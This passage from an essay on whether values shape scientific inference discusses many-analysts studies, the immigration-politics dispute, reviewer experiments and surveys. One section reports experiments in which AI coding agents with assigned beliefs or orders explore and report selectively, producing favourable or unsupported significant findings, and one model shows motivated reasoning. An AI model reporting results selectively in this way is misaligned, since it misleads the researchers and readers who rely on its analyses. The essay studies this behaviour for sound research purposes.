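The analysts agreed much more about conclusions. In 74 per cent of the reanalyses they reached the original conclusion, in 24 per cent they found no effect or couldn't tell, and in 2 per cent they found the opposite effect. For 34 of the 100 studies, every analyst agreed with the original. If each reanalysis had the same 74 per cent chance of agreeing, five would all agree for only about 22 of the 100 studies, so the disagreements were probably concentrated in certain studies. Analysts agreed more often about experiments than about observational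 studies.

These figures could be too high or too low. The analysts had the original paper, which may have biased them towards its conclusion, but some may have wanted to find something new.

Scatter of this kind isn't evidence that values influenced anyone. If a hundred people guess a cow's weight, their guesses will vary even if nobody cares what it weighs. To show that wishes matter, one would have to find that sellers guess higher than buyers. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the images in the same way, and their conclusions differed, although few people have political feelings about how to prepare brain scans. Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the scatter either. *Claims,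 Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, reports that expertise didn't explain the variation in three many-analysts studies, including the one on red cards.

But scatter does let values affect results, because a biased researcher can choose the defensible analysis that gives the answer they prefer. Aczel and colleagues found one pattern that looks like more than scatter, with the original effects averaging 0.73 and the reanalysed ones 0.49. The original researchers may have leaned towards large effects, or the reanalysts towards small ones. Aczel and colleagues suggest that committing to a method in advance could reduce this lean, but that the scatter would remain because different researchers would choose different methods. Even if the original researchers leaned towards large effects because they wanted publishable results, that isn't a political motive,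 so this pattern is weak evidence of political influence.

### The immigration experiment

In 2018, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues called for volunteers and asked teams of one to three researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their paper, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis…* (2022), is the best-known attempt to connect differences in results with researchers' politics.

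The organisers supplied immigration figures and data from the International Social Survey Programme, which had asked people in many countries whether the government should provide things like health care, housing and a decent living for the unemployed. The experiment then went as follows:

1. The researchers answered questions about their expertise, their views on immigration and whether they believed the hypothesis.
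2. Each team reproduced part of a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had mostly found no effect.
3. Each team designed what it thought was the best test and submitted a plan.
4. The teams ran their analyses and reported their estimates and conclusions.

Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result. Of the 73 teams that finished, one decided that the data couldn't test the hypothesis, and another's models produced no numbers. The other 71 teams, with 158 researchers, produced 1,253 models, each with its own estimate.

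Slightly more than half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A quarter were significantly negative, meaning that immigration was associated with less support for social policies, and 17 per cent were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 verdicts, because some gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and called it untestable in 12.

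Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the variation using 107 common features of the analyses and the teams, including choices of method, but 95.2 per cent of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. Researchers' characteristics accounted for at most 1.2 per cent, and neither expertise nor views on immigration had a significant association with the results. Breznau and colleagues concluded that most of the variation came from many small decisions that followed no obvious pattern.

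The sociologist Per Engzell thought this sounded more alarming than it was. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell 2023), he pointed out that the teams had tested several hypotheses, since immigration could reduce support for unemployment benefits without reducing support for health care. Most estimates were also close to zero, as in the study the teams had started from, and much of the variation was between estimates from the same team. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that differences between teams made up 11.2 per cent of the total variation, enough for the teams to reach opposing conclusions.

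That 11.2 per cent is also the most that politics could explain. A team has the same members for all its models, so their politics can't explain why its own estimates differ from each other. The 1.2 per cent is roughly a tenth of that maximum, which is small but not as negligible as it sounds.

### A link with researchers' politics

The Harvard economist George Borjas noticed a correlation in the experiment's public data between the researchers' views on immigration and their results, according to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*. In January 2026, he and Nate Breznau, one of the original organisers, reported in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* that the researchers' politics had mattered after all.

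The researchers had rated on a scale from 0 to 6 whether their country should make its immigration laws tougher or relax them. Nearly half chose 5 or 6, the most relaxed options. Fewer than 8 per cent chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6, and anti-immigration if at least one member chose 1 or 2. (They counted two teams that fitted both descriptions as pro-immigration.)

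| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Models | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Large, significant negative estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Large, significant positive estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

"Large" here means in the lowest or highest tenth of all the estimates. The averages are in the order one would expect if politics mattered, but the most striking percentages represent few models, about 16 for the 11.9 per cent and five for the 3.7 per cent.

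The raw gap between the pro- and anti-immigration averages was 0.033. Borjas and Breznau gave each team equal weight and adjusted for its size and its members' academic disciplines, statistical skill and experience of the topic. The gap grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. The middle 80 per cent of all the estimates ran from −0.071 to 0.052, so the adjusted gap was more than two-thirds as wide as that range.

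They traced much of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey's questions into one measure of support
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by how many arrive
- whether to use a model that allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the survey from 2016

No single choice made much difference, but combinations of choices did. The teams used 58 combinations. Borjas and Breznau averaged all the estimates from each combination, then compared the averages for the combinations that pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams had chosen. The averages were 0.058 higher for the pro-immigration teams' combinations, which is 68 per cent of the gap of 0.085. When Borjas and Breznau measured politics by the share of each team's members with strong views, the figure was 54 per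 cent.

This calculation probably makes the five choices look more important than they were. If every team had picked a different combination, each combination's average would be one team's own result, and the choices would appear to explain the whole gap, whatever had caused it. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, so those averages came entirely from their own estimates.

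Borjas and Breznau also explained why the 2022 paper had missed the link. Its main analysis compared teams that had made similar choices of method, which hides any effect that politics has on results through those choices. It is like asking whether rain causes car crashes by comparing only days when the roads were equally slippery. This is a good criticism, but it can't be the whole explanation. Breznau and colleagues had also tested the correlation between views on immigration and each team's average result without holding any methods constant, and that wasn't significant either.

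### Wishes and expectations

If the gap is real, it doesn't seem to come from what the researchers expected to find. Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials* report a correlation of only −0.08 between views on immigration and belief in the hypothesis, and adjusting for that belief left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.084. This makes the finding more troubling. A researcher can reasonably use well-founded expectations to choose a method, for instance by distrusting one that gives absurd answers, but her opinion of immigration law is not evidence of what the survey shows.

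Nobody knows how the influence would have worked. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers who find an appealing result may stop looking because further analysis takes time. Stewart's team noticed that it had done much the same in its research on divorce. The plans that teams submitted in advance should have discouraged this, but many left out details.

Other participants had also graded the teams' methods without knowing who the teams were or what they had found. Moderate teams averaged the highest grade, 0.35 on a standardised scale. Anti-immigration teams averaged 0.03, and pro-immigration teams did worst, at −0.33. Borjas and Breznau take this as a sign that strong views in either direction go with worse research. But they concede that the graders may just have preferred conventional methods, and an unconventional method can be better.

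### How a control can reveal or create a link

The strongest objection is that the link depends on which controls one uses. According to the *Supplementary Materials*, with teams weighted equally and no controls, the gap is about 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03, which isn't significant. Controlling for academic discipline alone raises it to about 0.10. When politics is measured by a team's average score on the immigration question, the association is zero to two decimal places until one controls for discipline.

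Statisticians call this *suppression*. It can be perfectly genuine, as an invented example with 40 teams shows:

| | Pro-immigration teams | Anti-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sociologists | 15 teams, average 0.00 | 5 teams, average −0.08 |
| Political scientists | 5 teams, average 0.16 | 15 teams, average 0.08 |
| Everyone | 20 teams, average 0.04 | 20 teams, average 0.04 |

Overall, the pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams' average estimates are the same. But among both sociologists and political scientists, the pro-immigration teams' estimates are 0.08 higher on average. The difference doesn't appear in the overall averages because most of the anti-immigration teams belong to the discipline that gets higher estimates for some other reason, such as its preferred methods. It would therefore be right to control for discipline.

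A control can also create a link between politics and results by chance. Suppose politics has no effect and the teams' results differ only by luck. If an analyst controls for discipline, the comparison depends on the disciplines that contain teams with different politics. With only nine anti-immigration teams spread across the disciplines, one or two odd results could produce a gap. An analyst who tries several sets of controls is even more likely to find one.

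Telling which has happened requires a reason to expect suppression. Borjas and Breznau say they control for discipline because disciplines teach different methods and may also shape or attract different political views. But the control can uncover a hidden link only if the disciplines friendlier to immigration also tend to get lower estimates for reasons unrelated to politics. Auspurg and Brüderl, quoted at length in *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, object that Borjas and Breznau never explain why this should be so. They add that suppression is rare and often means the analyst has used the wrong model.

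### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, also criticise how Borjas and Breznau classified teams by discipline. Many teams had members from several disciplines, so Borjas and Breznau sorted them into elaborate categories, such as three-person teams made up mainly of sociologists but led by a political scientist. Some categories contained only one team.

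Such a control gives each category its own adjustment, set to whatever value best fits the results in that category. If a category contains only one team, the adjustment fits that team's average perfectly whatever its politics, so the team stays in the dataset but no longer affects the estimated gap. Auspurg and Brüderl say that this happened to four teams, that their combined 80 estimates contradicted the claim about ideology, and that the link is no longer significant once those teams count.

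They also found that the link disappears if one measures and weights the results as in the 2022 paper. They tried 84 versions of the analysis, and the link was significant in three of them, Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two very similar ones.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that nothing in the critique requires them to correct their conclusions. In the June 2026 version, they also suggest that Auspurg and Brüderl may be biased, because the two have rechecked more than ten studies and found every one fragile. That is possible, but people tend to recheck studies they already doubt, and the critics' record doesn't affect whether four teams dropped out of the comparison.

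Whether the result holds without the coding matters more than whether to call the coding an error. In the *Supplementary Materials*, Borjas and Breznau sorted teams only by the lead author's discipline. This gives about six categories, so fewer teams should be alone in theirs. The gap was 0.068, with a standard error of 0.028. The result therefore doesn't depend entirely on the elaborate categories, although this version keeps Borjas and Breznau's other disputed choices.

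Each side can also cite many analyses. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions and found a link in 88 per cent of them, counting anything with a *p*-value below 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl found no link in 81 of their 84. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the versions use the same 71 teams. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) points out that estimates from one dataset aren't independent, so 883 of them can't be treated as 883 separate experiments. The counts also depend on which versions each side thought reasonable. In a related dispute, Ganslmeier and Vlandas complained in *Reply to Auspurg* (2025) that researchers often can't agree on which models are justified.

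The statistician Andrew Gelman mocked the exchange in *The new rule in economics*. Borjas and Breznau's paper put a star beside results with a *p*-value below 0.10, where Gelman expected 0.05, and their reply put one beside results below 0.20. Several readers answered that economists have long used 0.10, but nobody defended 0.20. Gelman's more serious point was that the data are noisy and both sides rely too much on statistical significance. He doesn't think an effect is zero just because its *p*-value misses a threshold.

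That seems the right way to read this experiment. Without any controls, the gap of 0.05 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.11, so the data are consistent both with politics making no difference and with it making as much difference as Borjas and Breznau claim. Their *p*-value of 0.008 for the adjusted gap also overstates the evidence, because they tested the pattern on the same data in which Borjas had noticed it. They acknowledge that their results are exploratory, that nine anti-immigration teams are very few, and that some researchers may have hidden unpopular views. The researchers' politics were also not assigned at random, which is hard to do with people. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) uses AI analysts, whose instructions can be varied at will.

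The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that values affected inference. Settling the question would require many more teams with restrictive views on immigration, and sociology departments may have few researchers who hold such views.

### Whether "positive" is the pro-immigration answer

Both sides assume that a pro-immigration researcher would like to find that immigration increases support for social programmes. A reader of *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* questioned this in a comment. The reader's libertarian friends favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for the welfare state, while many left-of-centre academics who favour immigration hope it will increase that support.

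The result a researcher would want therefore depends on their opinions of both immigration and the welfare state, but Borjas and Breznau's analysis uses only the first. Someone who likes both will welcome a positive estimate, because it means they don't have to choose between them. Someone who likes immigration but dislikes the welfare state may welcome a negative one. Someone who dislikes both might be torn, since a negative estimate would be a useful argument against immigration but would also mean that immigration had an effect they approve of.

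Borjas and Breznau treat support for social programmes as a sign of social cohesion, which would make a positive estimate good news about immigration. Most participants probably saw it that way, since more than 80 per cent were sociologists or political scientists and few people in either field are libertarians. But if even a few teams wanted the opposite result, the analysis would misclassify them. This would tend to hide a real influence of values rather than create a false one. It would be better to ask the researchers beforehand which result they hope to get.

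### Reviewers who saw reversed conclusions

The influence of politics is easier to isolate in people who judge research than in people who produce it, because an experimenter can change a study's conclusion and keep the rest the same. Borjas and Breznau describe two such experiments.

In 1975 Stephen Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists a manuscript that compared the well-being of student activists who had occupied a campus building with that of other students. They randomly gave each psychologist one of two versions, which were identical except that the activists had better well-being in one and worse in the other. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly higher when the activists had better well-being.

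In a similar experiment, Henning Finseraas and colleagues (2022) asked Norwegian researchers to review an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups. All the reviewers saw the same research design, but only some saw a conclusion with left-liberal implications. Those reviewers rated the *design* higher than the others did.

These experiments avoid the main problem with the immigration study. Reviewers were randomly assigned to see different conclusions, so their disciplines and skills can't explain the difference in their ratings, and the result doesn't depend on a disputed choice of controls. The experiments are good evidence that a study's conclusion can change how experts rate its methods. The obvious explanation is the conclusion's political slant, but reviewers may also have responded to how believable they found it.

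A defender of the reviewers could say that it is sometimes reasonable to judge a method by its results. If a kitchen scale shows that a newborn baby weighs 40 kilograms, anyone would conclude that the scale is broken. A psychologist who had good evidence that activists are generally happy would have some reason to suspect a study that found them miserable. This defence works only if the reviewers' expectations rested on evidence, and the experiments as Borjas and Breznau describe them don't separate what reviewers expected from what they wanted. The defence is also stronger for a general verdict on a manuscript than for a rating of its design, which the reviewers could read for themselves.

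Biased reviewing could distort a field even if every author in it were neutral. Suppose 100 sound studies reach a left-leaning conclusion and 100 equally sound ones reach the opposite conclusion. If reviewers accept 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, the journals will publish 60 studies on one side and 40 on the other, and readers may mistake this for the balance of the evidence. Some journals already have a remedy, the registered report, in which reviewers decide whether to accept a study before anyone has collected the data, when there is no conclusion to like or dislike.

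## Experiments in which AI analysts are given opposing beliefs

Only nine anti-immigration teams took part in the immigration experiment, and nobody could randomly assign researchers their politics. Experimenters can assign something similar to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to write and run code. They can give the same model the same data and question many times, change only the paragraph describing its assigned beliefs, and log every analysis it tries, including those left out of its report.

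Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, did this with four questions that divide researchers:

- whether people in countries with more immigrants are less willing to back welfare programmes
- whether drinking coffee is good or bad for people
- whether teenagers who use social media have worse mental health
- whether body weight depends on the balance between two groups of gut bacteria

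The researchers wrote two opposing beliefs for each question and gave each belief to 20 agents. In the immigration experiment, they told one group that they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermined support for redistribution, and told the other that they wanted the laws relaxed and thought immigration might even increase support for social programmes. They told both groups to analyse the data rigorously, and did not tell either group to aim for a particular result.

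Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, using the results of each round to decide what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. An AI reviewer from a different company checked the 160 reports for major errors and passed 137 of them, and the pass rates of the two sides did not differ significantly. People with advanced statistical training also rated 40 of the reports, with three raters per report. At least two of the three raters passed 31 of these reports, though raters often disagreed.

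### How the gap grew

Among the immigration reports that passed, the pro-immigration agents' estimates were 0.020 higher on average than the anti-immigration agents'. The two groups' estimates of the change in support for welfare would therefore differ by two percentage points for a one-percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population.

To find out whether the agents were disagreeing about a real pattern, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among the countries and survey years, so that Sweden in 2006 might get Japan's figure for 1996. Any link between immigration and support for welfare in the shuffled data would be a coincidence. The gap fell to 0.008 but didn't disappear, and what remained can only have come from the agents' choices. The gap may have been larger on the real data because real patterns differ from one measure to another, which gives an agent more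 to choose from.

In the first round, the two sides' average estimates were nearly identical on all four questions. The estimates moved apart over the next nine rounds, and further apart when each agent chose its main finding. So the beliefs affected both which models the agents tried (exploration) and which of their results they chose to report (selective reporting).

The agents' choice of immigration measure shows how their exploration worked. Statistical models that used the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those that used the rate of arrival tended to give positive ones. The odds of using the arrival rate were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

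Selective reporting can produce a gap between agents' findings even when they explore the same models. Suppose two agents have the same 100 estimates, spread in a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. If one reports the tenth highest and the other the tenth lowest, their findings will differ by about 0.026, though neither has miscalculated or even picked its most extreme estimate.

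Auspurg and Brüderl argued that the teams in the football study were answering different questions. To test whether this also explained the gap between the agents, Miao and colleagues made every agent use the number of immigrants and a single combined measure of support for welfare. A gap remained, so the beliefs affected more than the choice of what to measure.

### Two readings of one regression

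In one example from the logs, two agents with opposite beliefs ran the simplest analysis, which pools people from every country and ignores lasting differences between countries. Both got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent noted that the estimates consistently linked more immigration to less support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent noted that most of the estimates were not statistically significant and that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds". It decided to try models that compare each country with itself at different times.

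That was a sensible objection. Countries with many immigrants differ from countries with few in wealth, history and existing welfare states, and a careful reviewer might well have asked for the same change. But the other agent had the same reason to object and didn't. Stewart's team had noticed the same double standard in its own divorce research.

The pro-immigration agent also didn't choose a method that reliably favours its side. Among the 4,392 agent models that Miao and colleagues collected and that passed review, those that compared countries with themselves were somewhat less likely to give positive estimates. The agent's belief gave it a reason to keep looking, and looking until it finds a result it likes can produce a biased result even if every step is defensible.

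### The comparison with human teams

Miao and colleagues report a gap of 0.028 between human teams in the immigration experiment, and conclude that the agents reproduced 72 per cent of it. I wouldn't put much weight on this figure, because the human gap is in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl think the link between the teams' politics and their results is a statistical artefact.

The two gaps also don't measure the same thing. Miao and colleagues say they classed human teams as anti-immigration if they strongly believed the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for welfare. Borjas and Breznau had classed them by whether they wanted tougher immigration laws, which was almost unrelated to that belief. Miao and colleagues count 516 analyses by anti-immigration teams, while Borjas and Breznau counted 134.

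The units may not match either. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, describe the human estimates as standardised, whereas the agents reported changes in the probability that someone supports welfare. If that is right, the ratio of the two gaps means little. None of this affects the main result, that agents with opposite instructions reported different findings from the same data.

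### Noise, expectations and orders

AI agents disagree even when nobody gives them a belief. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) reported 480 attempts by six language models to analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models were asked whether departments that make more appointments reappoint a larger share of people. Runs with identical prompts and settings could give substantially different answers. Across all the runs, the estimated slopes varied in both size and sign, though most were not statistically significant. Much of the variation came from routine choices about the data, such as how to handle missing values.

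So a disagreement between one pro-immigration agent and one anti-immigration agent is no evidence that their beliefs mattered. Miao and colleagues could detect an effect because they ran 20 agents on each side. If the beliefs made no difference, a gap as large as the one they found would occur by chance in only about 2 of every 10,000 experiments.

An AI analyst's choices also depend on its language model. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents ten years of trading data on an American investment fund and assigned them no beliefs. Two versions of Claude consistently preferred different measures. When the agents estimated how fast trading volume had grown, the middle half of their estimates covered a range of almost 11 percentage points a year. Nearly all the disagreement came from whether they counted shares or dollars. Among agents that made the same choice, the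 range was at most a quarter of a percentage point. An agent without an assigned belief is therefore not a neutral baseline for the others.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, also from February 2026, compared the effect of telling AI agents what to expect with the effect of ordering them to look for a favourable result. It covered 4,946 runs on three datasets, including the football one, and an AI auditor passed 3,303 of them. Telling some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and others that it was true made only a modest difference to how often they found support for it. Ordering agents to search for the most favourable analysis made a much bigger difference. Depending on the dataset, the rate of support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive orders than under the sceptical instructions. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs under the aggressive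 orders, which reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

Alizadeh and colleagues found something similar with the immigration data. In 20 runs each, two agents were told that they believed immigration strongly reduced support for social policies and so favoured tougher immigration laws. The agents changed their methods, but their average estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007, slightly away from the belief. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for one agent and from three to four for the other, which could easily be chance.

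This conflicts with what Miao and colleagues found, but differences in design might explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, told the agents to recall their perspective in every round, and made each choose a single main finding. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none and averaged all the models in each run. Averaging would hide selective reporting, but not the kind of drift during exploration that Miao and colleagues saw. An experiment would have to vary these differences one at a time to find out which matters.

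Alizadeh and colleagues then ordered the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. One agent, Claude Code, had supported the hypothesis in two runs out of 20 and now supported it in 18, although its estimates had barely changed. In 12 of the 20 runs its plan contained no rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. The order mostly affected the step Rudner wrote about, deciding whether the evidence is strong enough. The other agent, Codex, supported the hypothesis in only five runs, up from three.

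### The m-value

If reports on both sides can pass review, readers need a way to tell whether a result is typical of the analyses someone could have run. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with a number called the *m-value*. The "m" stands for "multiverse", the set of all reasonable analyses of one dataset.

To calculate a *p*-value, a statistician holds the analysis fixed and works out how often chance would produce data at least as extreme if there were no effect. To calculate an m-value, one holds the data fixed and varies the analysis:

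1. Have agents with opposing beliefs, and some with none, produce a large number of analyses, and discard those that fail review.
2. Find the share of the remaining results that are at least as low as the reported one, and the share that are at least as high.
3. Double the smaller share.

If ten analyses in 1,000 give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.02.

The 4,392 analyses of the immigration question cost about $100 to produce. After Miao and colleagues set aside the most extreme 5 per cent, the rest still included statistically significant results in both directions. The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If these had been typical of the agents' analyses, about 5 per cent would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 per cent did. Among statistically significant results, the figure was 40 per cent for the human teams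 and 17 per cent for the agents.

Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of selective reporting by the human teams, but the agents may instead have tried too few methods. Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored a narrower range of methods than human researchers had on a similar task. If that is also true here, many human results will look extreme simply because the agents never tried similar methods. About a fifth of the human analyses did use kinds of model that the agents hadn't. Miao and colleagues got very similar m-values with a different company's agents, but both sets of agents could have missed the same methods.

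An unusual result can be correct. If 98 out of 100 analysts forget to allow for something important, the correct results from the other two may well have the smallest m-values. The m-value measures how far a result is from the others, so a small one is a good reason to ask how the analyst reached the result, but not to reject it.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, propose a test that needs only one agent. They reset the agent, run it again on random parts of the data, and check whether it picks the same analysis more often when the result looks good. Suppose it picks the analysis in 20 per cent of all reruns, but in 60 per cent of those where the result is at least as impressive as the original. A reported *p*-value of 0.02 should then be multiplied by three, to 0.06. On the immigration data, one agent explicitly tried to limit its search, yet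 it picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Nobody can run this test on human researchers, because they would remember what they did the first time.

### Whether a prompted belief is a value

These experiments are weaker evidence about values than they first appear. The belief that coffee is healthy is about a fact, as are the beliefs about social media and gut bacteria. In the immigration experiment, the agents were given a political preference, but it always came with a matching belief about the evidence, and either could have caused the gap. Separating the two would require agents that want tougher laws but expect immigration to have no effect on support for welfare, and agents with the opposite combination.

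An order to find support for a hypothesis is closer to a value in that it gives the agent something to aim for. Gunsilius and colleagues found that even a mild version had a large effect. When they asked four agents for a compelling finding in simulated data that contained no real effects, the agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 per cent of the time. But an agent that follows such an order is more like a research assistant doing what they were told than a scientist acting on their own convictions.

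The agents may also have been playing the part of biased scientists, having learned from human writing that describes them. A model told that it is a scientist with strong views, and reminded of those views ten times, may do what such a scientist would do in a story. Its training text may even have included accounts of the experiment it is supposed to replicate. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, some agents repeated published findings instead of analysing the data.

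Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, avoided this problem by assigning no beliefs. Yang first measured what four AI models already believed, then asked them whether an exposure caused throat cancer in a set of invented health records. The exposure was harmful in these records, and the numbers were the same each time, but the exposure was labelled as alcohol in some runs and Covid vaccination in others. In every run about alcohol, one model, GLM-5.2, concluded that the exposure was harmful, but it did so in only 12 per cent of the runs about vaccination.

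That could be good reasoning, since anyone who knows the medical literature should need more evidence to believe that a vaccine causes throat cancer. So Yang looked at how the models reached their answers. The models could go wrong by adjusting for events after the exposure, such as later medical visits. In the first set of records, this mistake hid the harm. Yang made a second set in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful.

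| Share of GLM-5.2's runs that preferred the mistaken method | Alcohol | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake hides a real harm | 40% | 72% |
| Mistake creates a false harm | 20% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 made the mistake more often for whichever exposure, alcohol or vaccines, the mistake helped produce the expected answer. A belief that the two work differently in the body can't easily explain this, because it would lead the model to prefer the same method in both sets of records. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the mistaken method in either set, so the bias isn't inevitable.

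Yang's experiment addresses the worry that the models may only be acting a part, but it tests beliefs about what causes cancer rather than values. Experimenters might test values more directly by giving data to models whose goals they have changed through training, such as those that learned to write insecure code, and asking for an analysis without telling the models what to believe or whom to imitate.

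## Surveys of philosophers and scientists, and tests of public trust

The experiments on human and AI analysts tested whether values affect conclusions. Researchers have used questionnaires to study whether people think values should affect conclusions, and whether the public would trust scientists who admitted having values.

### What philosophers answered

In autumn 2020 the organisers of the PhilPapers survey invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to answer multiple-choice questions about philosophy, and 1,785 completed it. Everyone got 40 main questions, on subjects such as God and free will, and ten drawn at random from another 60. They could then answer the other 50 if they wanted to. One of the 60, as PhilPapers' *Survey questions* words it, was "is ideal scientific reasoning necessarily sensitive or insensitive to non-epistemic values?" These are the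 answers that 961 philosophers accepted or leaned towards:

| Answer | Philosophers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Necessarily value-laden | 423 | 44.0% |
| Can be either | 299 | 31.1% |
| Necessarily value-free | 170 | 17.7% |
| Other | 69 | 7.2% |

About 150 more saw the question but skipped it or said they didn't know enough about it. Many of those who answered had volunteered for extra questions, but the philosophers who were assigned this one at random gave similar answers.

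Elliott finds opposition to the value-free ideal among philosophers of science. Whether philosophers in general share it depends on how one counts the middle answer, that ideal reasoning can be either value-free or value-laden. Only 44 per cent chose "necessarily value-laden", so there is no consensus on that answer. But people who chose the middle answer also deny that ideal reasoning has to be value-free, and the two answers together make up 75 per cent. Even some firm critics of the ideal ought to choose the middle answer. Havstad and Brown's version of Douglas's argument, for example, covers only errors with foreseeable consequences, so anyone who relies on it ought to say that ideal reasoning can be either.

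The question also doesn't define "scientific reasoning". A philosopher who counts the choice of topic as part of reasoning could answer "value-laden" and still accept the value-free ideal for inference.

Philosophers in general seem more attached to the ideal than the specialists Elliott describes. Most respondents work on other subjects, such as epistemology, metaphysics and ethics, so perhaps they haven't read the arguments that persuaded the specialists. But people who find the ideal obviously correct may also choose not to specialise in values in science. Something similar probably happens in the philosophy of religion, where most specialists believe in God although two-thirds of philosophers are atheists. Agreement among specialists is weaker evidence for their view if most of them held it before they specialised.

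On a related question, 70 per cent of respondents thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19 per cent thought they can't. This suggests that pure-fact rationalism is unpopular, but it doesn't show that the 70 per cent think values explain such disagreements. Two people might disagree because they started with different hunches about which theories are plausible.

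### What scientists answered

In *Experimental Philosophy of Science and Philosophical Differences across the Sciences*, Robinson, Gonnerman and O'Rourke analysed answers from workshops that help interdisciplinary research teams understand each other. Before any discussion, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Value-neutral scientific research is possible" on a five-point scale. The analysis covered 134 life scientists, 72 physical scientists and mathematicians, and 58 social and behavioural scientists.

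The social scientists agreed with the statement less than either of the other groups. Robinson and colleagues call this result tentative, because it narrowly missed statistical significance after they corrected for testing 28 statements. The groups didn't detectably differ over another statement, "Objectivity implies an absence of values by the researcher".

The word "possible" also makes the answers hard to interpret. A sociologist who thinks value-neutral research is impossible may still think everyone should get as close to it as they can, while a physicist may think it is possible but irresponsible. They may also have different research in mind, and if the sociologist is thinking about divorce and the physicist about electrons, both could be right. Robinson and colleagues think such a difference is unlikely, since the participants had come to discuss science across disciplines, but they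 can't rule it out.

*Gender and Scientists' Views about the Value-Free Ideal* (2018) reviewed the few earlier surveys and concluded that they cast doubt on whether the value-free ideal is the dominant view among scientists, although their questionnaires had important limitations. A first trial of an improved questionnaire strengthened that conclusion and found that scientists' views varied with their gender.

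The University of Waterloo's *Moving Beyond Anecdotes* (2026) reports on a much larger survey, answered by more than 2,000 scientists and engineers at 54 research universities in Canada and the United States. The researchers drew a random sample and described the study as being about collaboration so that it wouldn't attract only people who like philosophy. Roughly two-thirds of respondents said that understanding how social and ethical values affect research should be a medium or high priority in their field.

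That doesn't mean that two-thirds reject the value-free ideal, because someone who wants to keep values out of inference has good reason to find out how they get in. The survey also found that 77 per cent of respondents thought philosophy of science benefits their field, but only 39 per cent thought most of their colleagues viewed it positively. If scientists misjudge their colleagues' views about values in the same way, the value-free ideal could look more popular in a laboratory than it is.

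### The argument from public trust

Some defenders of the value-free ideal argue that the public would stop trusting science if scientists gave up the ideal. In 2018 the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright found this argument in the work of W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and civil rights campaigner. Du Bois thought that a democracy needs citizens who can use what scientists discover. He argued that citizens won't rely on scientists whom they suspect of adjusting results to help a cause, even a good one, so scientists should aim only at the truth while doing research.

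The philosopher Stephen John has a related worry about openness. If most people believe that good science is value-free, a scientist who admits to having values will look biased even if the work is sound. Put together, the argument is roughly this:

1. Society does better when people trust sound science.
2. Most people think that sound science is value-free.
3. So people will lose trust in scientists whose values they can see.
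4. So scientists should keep values out of their inferences.

Even if the public trusts scientists less when their values are visible, it doesn't follow that scientists should give up their values, because they could hide them instead. An argument from public trust to the value-free ideal must also assume that scientists shouldn't deceive the public, or that the public would eventually find out. Both assumptions are plausible, but the first is a moral claim, which opinion polls can't test.

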